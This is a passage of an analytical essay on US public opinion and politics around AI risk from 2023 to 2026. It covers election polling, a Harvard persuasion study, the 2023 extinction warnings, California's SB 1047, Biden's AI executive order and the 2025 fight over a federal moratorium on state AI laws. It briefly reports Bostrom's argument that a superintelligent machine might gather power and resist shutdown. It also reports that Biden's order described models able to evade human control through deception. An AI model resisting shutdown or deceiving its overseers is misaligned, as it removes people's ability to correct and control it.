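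A poll's response scale affects how large its numbers look. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50 percent of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" just before the election. In Pew's autumn survey, 84 percent called it "very important" to their vote, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). "Extremely" is a higher bar than "very", so the lower figure doesn't show that the economy was becoming less important to voters. *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (YouGov, 2026) suggests the opposite, reporting that inflation had been the top issue for four years and that its importance reached a new high in October.

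In February 2026, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most to their vote: the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes or climate change. Neither this list nor Napolitan's list of ten issues included AI, so a voter who cared only about AI would have had to pick another answer. Such polls aren't evidence that AI ranks low with voters, but they do suggest that the pollsters didn't yet regard it as a standard election issue.

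One compromise is to let people name several problems. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,146 adults for the five most important problems they wanted the government to work on. An issue that most people rank fourth would appear in that survey but not in Gallup's. Even so, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that AI ranked well behind the economy and living costs in an AP-NORC survey.

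Questions about AI alone produce the highest numbers. Harbath reported in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents give up nothing by wanting a candidate to have a plan, and the question also combines AI regulation with job protection, which is popular in its own right.

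Congressional staff seem to have concluded from the rankings that few voters see AI as a top issue. When Punchbowl News asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms, 93 percent chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent chose AI and data centres. Democratic and Republican staff barely differed. Their expectation could be partly self-fulfilling, because candidates whose advisers think nobody votes on AI have little reason to bring it up, and voters then hear less about it.

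### Neither party owns the issue

A voter who cares about AI also needs to know which candidate to support. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew Research Center survey that asked 3,554 adults which party they agreed with on a range of issues. On AI policy, 51 percent agreed with neither. On economic policy, 37 percent agreed with the Democrats and 36 percent with the Republicans, leaving about a quarter who chose neither or didn't answer. On crime, Republicans led by 43 to 29 percent.

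That 51 percent probably includes some people who know what each party proposes and dislike both, and others who don't know what either party proposes. The second group is likely to be large, since party leaders had given voters few consistent cues. A party could win over the uninformed just by taking a clear position, but it would have to change its policy to win over those who had already rejected it.

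A deep split among voters doesn't explain the lack of a trusted party on AI. In an Ipsos poll summarised by AI Directory, more than 60 percent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI and wanted development to slow down. If the candidates don't differ on these issues either, a voter can care a good deal about AI and still have no way to express that by voting.

Pew's July survey also shows that concern about AI does not necessarily make it a priority for voters. Adults were about as concerned about AI's role in the economy as about ordinary economic problems: 49 percent were very concerned about it, compared with 56 percent about petrol prices and 44 percent about people who want work being unable to find it. But when Pew asked registered voters what they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, economic issues came first by a wide margin, and many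 people specifically mentioned prices. Many voters also had the president in mind. Daniller and colleagues found that 42 percent of voters thought of their vote as one against Donald Trump and 22 percent as one for him.

### How firm the opinions are

The low priority voters give AI would matter less if their views on it were firm, because firm views could still affect their votes when AI becomes a bigger issue. Experiments are the best way to test how firm those views are, since researchers can change what people read or hear and see whether their answers change.

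The simplest kind of test changes the wording of a survey question. YouGov did this in 2023 with a question about pausing AI development, and adding arguments made little difference. But one sentence in a questionnaire has little influence compared with months of campaign advertising.

A second kind makes people weigh one good thing against another. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries in December 2025, with 14,239 respondents, 2,012 of them in the United States. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether the government or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers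 could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, or about 56 percent to 44 in a two-way choice. That effect was roughly four times as large as the effect of either other feature. Americans were among those with the strongest preference for safety. They also preferred government to company control, and had no clear preference between national and international rules. Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right made no difference to the kind of regulation they wanted, which fits the Ipsos finding that the two parties' voters largely agree.

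This is better evidence than a poll in which people say yes to safety, because choosing safety meant giving up a proposal that promised innovation. The choice was hypothetical, though, and it was always between two ways of regulating AI, never between regulating AI and addressing another issue, such as the price of insulin. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but the experiment didn't change anyone's sense of the risk, so it can't show that frightening people would make them want stricter rules.

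*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a more direct test of persuasion, at a public lecture at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. The event centered on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

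About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, though with ranges this broad, a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

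Most of the movement came from people who had heard little about the subject. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate (%) | Lowered it (%) | Average change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 | 10 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 | 3 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 20 | −4 |

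The newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. About an hour was enough to make some people both more worried and more confident. That may be good news for advocates, since most Americans are newcomers too. It also suggests that these opinions were not firm to begin with, and an equally able speaker on the other side might have changed them back.

The audience did not resemble the electorate. They had chosen to spend an evening at a talk about extinction, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Respondents knew which answers the speaker hoped for, and 40 people who answered the first survey had no matching answer to the second, so the unconvinced may have been more likely to drop out. Kestin and Soares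 acknowledge most of these problems. They also measured the change that same evening, while the arguments were fresh, so the study can't show whether the effect lasted a week.

Their survey also shows how loosely people can use the word "priority". Before the talk, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 96 percent agreed afterwards. Kestin and Soares note that 70 percent of voters in a national YouGov poll agreed with the same statement in July 2023. Respondents to both could agree without ranking AI risk against other priorities.

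A better test of lasting persuasion would randomly assign people to hear a case for alarm, a rebuttal or something unrelated, then question them again weeks later. It would also have them rank AI against other issues, because someone can raise their estimate of the danger by 12 points and still vote based on petrol prices. Annenberg's repeated survey is a partial substitute. It suggests that individuals' views of AI's effect on the country are moderately stable, but it wasn't an experiment and didn't ask about extinction.

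### Why worry does not become priority

One explanation is that people don't believe in the danger very deeply. They can tell a pollster that AI will probably end humanity without committing to anything. A serious belief should affect what people want from politicians, but voters in *The Argument*'s poll who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to rank AI highly as an issue. The two conflicting majorities in the 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll also suggest that respondents hadn't thought much about the matter. Critics of AI safety politics can reasonably ask why Congress should treat such answers as a demand for action.

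But voters can believe a danger is real and still rank it low. Someone in Los Angeles may be sure that a great earthquake will hit the city one day and still vote on rents, particularly if no candidate has an earthquake plan. Likewise, a voter may think extinction from AI is likely but vote on other issues because they expect it in a hundred years or think neither party would prevent it. Most Americans, 51 percent according to Pew, had no party to turn to on AI. An open-ended question about the country's main problem measures what people want dealt with now, so it will tend to miss dangers that seem distant or beyond anyone's control.

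The politics of data centres fits this second explanation. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72 percent of people opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Neighbours know where a data centre would be and can picture its effects, and a town council can refuse to approve it. People who have little to say about AI in a national survey may turn up to a meeting about a local data centre.

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed *The Argument*'s poll together, hold a version of this view. They argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can move quickly once they do. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. This is suggestive, but it would be stronger evidence if workers in those industries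 had been the ones to change their minds.

Fear of losing work to technology has grown, but so far it has not made jobs a national priority. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Over the same months of 2026, no more than 3 percent of Gallup's respondents named unemployment among the country's main problems. That share may have stayed low because most of the workers who feared losing their jobs still had them.

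Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion, was unpopular in advance, but in Jain's account the polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened. The comparison is limited because when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, women in some states lost access to a medical procedure, and voters already knew where each party stood. Neither is true of AI. Voters also couldn't respond to extinction after it happened. They could first experience a lesser harm, such as mass layoffs or a serious cyberattack, but they might then demand help with that harm rather than rules for superintelligence.

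The same uncertainty applies to policies that look popular now, because voters haven't yet felt the harm or seen what the policies would cost. Jain reports that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused the widespread problems that people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor-in-chief, replied that support depends on whether people imagine $15,000 or $50,000 each.

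A real AI scare would help separate the two explanations. If belief in the danger is shallow, voters should rank AI higher as an issue while the story leads the news, then lower again when coverage moves on. If people have been worried all along but had nothing to act on, its ranking should fall less, especially where candidates take opposing positions on AI.

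## The first wave of alarm, 2023 to 2024

The United States had a kind of AI scare in 2023, although no accident set it off. ChatGPT had made AI familiar to millions of people, and within six months of its release some of the scientists and executives who developed the technology were warning that it might kill everyone. A small group of researchers and donors had already been worrying about this for roughly two decades.

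### Before ChatGPT

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned a wider readership about the danger of machines far more capable than people. He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so such a machine might gather power and resist shutdown even if its designers had given it a harmless-sounding task. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later wrote popular books about the same danger.

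According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and then greatly increased its giving. Also in 2016, researchers published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a landmark technical paper, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened. In 2017, people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency donated to Yudkowsky's institute.

Many of the donors belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt put the movement's spending on AI risk at $1.6 billion and described the cause as top-down, with a few billionaires behind it. A few committed donors can keep an argument in circulation by paying for a campaign through years of public indifference, though the source of the money has no bearing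 on whether the argument is right.

The press paid little attention in those years. Two scholars collected articles from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* that used the words "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" between 1980 and 2023. They report in The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea* that AI was practically absent from such articles until 2015.

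### From ChatGPT to the White House

Coverage of AI increased almost immediately after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) describes news articles from before and after the release. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles and 3.5 percent of the MSN articles came from the first six months of the period. Stewart's *How popular is ChatGPT?* (2023) found from Google data that by February 2023, people were searching for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift.

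Most of this early interest was curiosity about a new product. The tone darkened that month, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published an unsettling conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Techdirt's *2023* (2023) quotes Microsoft's chief technology officer calling the piece one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history.

On March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark had co-founded, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety rules. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing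 facilities, and liability for harm. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories did not pause.

Some signatories had never expected the letter to bring about a moratorium. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with experts who signed, many of whom were more worried about present problems than about extinction. One of them, Joe Kwon, said that even if the moratorium failed, he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, which it did.

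Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he argued in *TIME* magazine that governments should shut down all large training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models, and suggested a new agency to do it. Critics suspected that licences would mainly protect large firms from smaller competitors.

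The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on May 30. The signatories called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them, including Altman, Hinton, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main rivals. Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, also signed.

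This statement had a different purpose from the March letter. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement published the same day, the organisers hoped to move extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. They left out any specific policy, which made the statement easy to endorse and let executives sign while their companies went on building larger models. Still, Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40 percent agreed with it.

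Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the technology critic Tristan Harris attended the first, and Tegmark spoke at a later one. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* treated Harris's presence as a sign that people who had exaggerated the harms of social media were now doing the same with AI. The forums introduced many senators to the subject but did not lead to a general law on AI safety.

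On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). An executive order directs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, so a president can issue one quickly and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 actions required of over 50 federal bodies.

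The strictest requirement was that companies developing very large models report on training, safety tests and who owned the data. Biden imposed it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence. It initially applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which would take a machine performing a billion billion operations a second about three years. Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who estimated that no existing model had reached the threshold and that GPT-4 fell just short, so the rule was aimed at the next generation.

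Biden's definition of a dangerous model also shows that specialists' worries had spread beyond their field. It covered models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or help amateurs make biological weapons. Less than a year earlier, few people outside the field had discussed models evading human control through deception.

### How large the wave was

Attention to AI and attention to the risk of extinction from it followed different paths. Coverage of AI in general rose fast and stayed high. Using a database of news stories, Columbia Journalism Review found that six months after its launch, ChatGPT was getting about as much airtime as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when Bitcoin prices peaked.

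Attention to the risk of extinction from AI rose between March and June 2023, when the two open letters came out. *TIME* put "The End of Humanity" on the cover of its June 12 issue. Searches about existential risk had fallen back by the end of the year. 2023 was also the first year in which the three newspapers in the study of "apocalypse" articles linked that word to AI more often than to nuclear war. This result measures how journalists used the word, and an article mocking the idea of an AI apocalypse would count the same as one endorsing it.

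Much less of the alarm reached ordinary people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides connected with chatbots. Even people worried about extinction rarely search for "AI extinction", so these figures probably understate interest. Still, they suggest that the warnings absorbed journalists and politicians far more than the public.

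### 2024: resignations and an election

In May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike left the company. The two had led its work on controlling future AI systems. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) treated Sutskever's departure as a defeat, arguing that OpenAI had lost its last influential leader known to question Altman's push to release AI quickly. ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause catastrophe.) OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* similarly reported that the industry's more prosperous vision of AI had drowned out the warnings.

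*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) offers an explanation based on timing. When Hinton resigned, AI was mostly a source of astonishment, and there was no popular backlash for his warning to join. The departures from OpenAI a year later followed a boardroom fight in which the directors had dismissed Altman and then reinstated him, so much of the public saw them as an internal company matter. This explanation is plausible, though Lichtenberg was writing with hindsight.

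AI played a small part in the 2024 presidential campaign. Republicans promised in their platform to repeal Biden's order on AI, which they said hindered innovation. The New York Review of Books cited the platform's technology plank, which also offered help to the cryptocurrency business, to explain why several Silicon Valley magnates had come to support Donald Trump. In her only debate with Trump, Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, described AI as a race that America should win. Neither candidate gave voters a reason to choose between them based on the risk of human extinction from AI. Of AI's dangers, voters were most likely to hear about deepfakes. In January, automated calls using an AI copy of Biden's voice had told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary.

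### California's SB 1047

The alarm came closest to producing a law in California. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in August. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes, submit them to the state attorney general, and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

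The bill divided the industry. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after it was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Opponents worried most about developers who publish their models for anyone to download and change, because those developers cannot control what others do with the copies. Weiss-Blatt reports that the liability provisions surprised academics and start-up founders, who built a coalition against the bill. Supporters answered that the cost threshold exempted small firms, and that the companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required.

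Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he also thought its stringent requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies. These objections are in tension, because if small models are just as dangerous, the remedy is a broader law, which would burden more companies. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the newsletter writer thezvi also disputed the burden, describing the safeguards as mostly a duty to adopt, publish and follow a safety policy.

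Both sides claimed that Californians agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59 percent support for the bill in July and 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. The institute described the bill to respondents as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken proper precautions, while the chamber described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and companies leaving California.

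The 42-point gap is ten times the largest difference in YouGov's 2023 wording test, which varied the arguments but kept the proposal the same. The SB 1047 pollsters in effect asked about two different bills. Few respondents can have known the bill well enough to notice, so both polls mostly measured reactions to a description. They suggest that safety testing is popular and bureaucracy is unpopular, but they don't show which description would have prevailed after a long public campaign.

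### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's order, along with a long list of Biden's other actions, on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. He formally notified Congress of the revocation in *House Document 119-28*. The move had been expected for months (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). Within days he signed another order on AI, in which he told his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

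Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months, but much of the work it required was due in that time. Most of the fixed deadlines in Harris and Jaikaran's list of its safety requirements came before August 2024, including those for testing guidelines and for an assessment of whether AI could help people make biological or nuclear weapons. Trump could not undo what officials had learned from those projects, but he could end the companies' duty to report, because only the order required it.

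### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the alarm in 2023 came from people who wanted stricter rules for AI. In June, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. Researchers who studied biased software, surveillance and working conditions argued that frightening stories about the future drew attention away from people AI was already hurting. Some added that these stories suited AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds valuable and because rules for hypothetical machines cost the companies nothing today.

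*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. This argument supports discussing extinction but does not settle whether doing so has drawbacks.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then draws effort away from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, so the two would have risen together even if neither affected the other. And extra investment would not necessarily make anyone less concerned about biased software. The paper is more sympathetic to the critics on executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves, and says they certainly could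 distract from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings about existential risk affect the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

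The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though the third experiment gave only weak support for this. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

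One result did favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of those tests would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The result then narrowly missed the threshold. It also did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

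This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. But participants could rate both kinds of harm highly, whereas editors and legislators have to choose between them. Much of the critics' complaint was about those choices, which Hoes and Gilardi did not test. The policy record gives the complaint little support. Biden devoted separate parts of his order to discrimination, workers, consumers and privacy. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with hypothetical harms, he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several of them about deepfakes, which were already doing harm.

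### What remained

After the first wave, general concern about AI did not fall in Pew's surveys, and concern about extinction dipped only temporarily in YouGov's. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. Otto reports in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that 7 percent named AI or something similar in December 2022, 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in the latest survey. With about 300 people in a sample, the step from 12 to 15 percent could easily be chance, but the rise from 7 to 24 percent is too large for that. Otto concedes that the method is rough and that some participants did not take the questions seriously. Even so, the idea that AI could cause human extinction seems to have kept spreading after the headlines stopped.

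AI did not become a priority for the public. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, and the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children showed the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Millions of Americans did respond to the threat of nuclear war, which is a difficulty for the first explanation. They reply that people in the 1980s had pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, their own memories of bombed cities.

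In November 2023, the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to test advanced models, and Britain created its own. Both institutes outlasted the executive order and survived the change in political mood, but under new names. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

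The advocacy groups kept their donors but changed their methods. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to make online content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Some videos that such groups backed left out the direst forecasts and showed existing systems behaving unexpectedly.

On the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill's sponsors promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety legislation. Wiener introduced a narrower bill the next year, and Newsom signed it.

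## The fight over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Three months before Newsom signed Wiener's narrower bill, Congress came close to making it unenforceable. The dispute was over preemption. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on many subjects, usually by replacing them with a national rule. A moratorium is a temporary form of preemption. It pauses the states' authority and need not come with any federal standard, as the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, explains.

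Until 2025, concern about AI had seldom forced members of Congress to take sides. A senator could attend Schumer's forums and call the technology worrying without offending anyone. A proposed ban on state AI laws required members to support or oppose it, and it threatened laws that governors had already signed and campaign groups had worked to win.

### From the House bill to the 99–1 vote

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the centre of Trump's domestic agenda. Under the text quoted by Mahoning Matters, states and cities could not have enforced any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) notes that states could still have kept general laws that treated AI like any other technology,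 and laws that made AI easier to deploy. For example, a state could have used its ordinary discrimination law against an employer whose software rejected older applicants, but it could not have required audits only of AI hiring tools.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium 29 to 24, according to Bracy's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. The full House passed the bill containing it 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, voted for the bill but later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill, though Republican leaders might then have dropped the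 moratorium or found another supporter.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill that would otherwise need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The Byrd rule restricts such bills to budgetary matters, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to require states that wanted certain broadband funds to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this, but the condition gave opponents a new argument. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), they warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the $500 million that the bill provided for AI.

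On Sunday, June 29, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent. News From The States reported that it cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws with certain aims, such as protecting children, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes a letter in which 130 organisations pointed out that this condition could still block state child-safety laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on Tuesday, July 1.

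*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the vote "a clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose the moratorium. It was, but the margin overstates how many senators objected to preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, and a tie would have left the provision in place, so removing it over Cruz's resistance required all 47 members of the Democratic caucus and at least four Republicans. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a journalist who counted three likely Republican opponents on Monday night, so the outcome depended on winning a fourth.

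Once it was clear that more Republicans would defect, the rest had little reason to go on record for a losing measure. Even Cruz voted to remove it. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports his acknowledgment that many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, which Mowshowitz attributes to a principle of opposing every amendment.

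### The coalition and what its members wanted

State officials had the most direct stake. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, wrote on the governors' behalf that they supported the bill and American dominance in AI but opposed losing their power to protect citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the Texas legislature had just passed protections for children and would not meet again in regular session for two years.

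Family and child-safety groups feared losing state laws against sexual deepfakes and limits on what chatbots can do with children. Blackburn shared that concern and also wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians from AI imitation. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before it preempted state laws, but she did not reject preemption in principle.

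Populist conservatives saw the technology industry as the enemy. Mike Davis, an activist who went on Steve Bannon's show to attack the moratorium, called it "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". The Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) traces this hostility partly to the belief that social media companies had stifled conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections. Some religious conservatives had a deeper objection. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors".

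Progressives and unions distrusted the same companies but wanted different rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the research group Data & Society defended state efforts to regulate the algorithms landlords use to set rents. The Teamsters, a union whose members include many truck drivers, called the moratorium a disaster for working people.

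AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year ban without a federal plan. But even the safety groups often campaigned on present harms. Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, warned about deepfake pornography and scams aimed at the elderly. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about extinction, concluded that the opposition that defeated the moratorium had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about".

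The coalition could be this broad because its members only had to agree to oppose overriding state AI laws. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch" state, while Data & Society wanted more rules on business. A vote to keep state laws satisfied both, but a national AI law would have required them to negotiate with each other.

In October 2025, some members of the coalition signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads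 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign.

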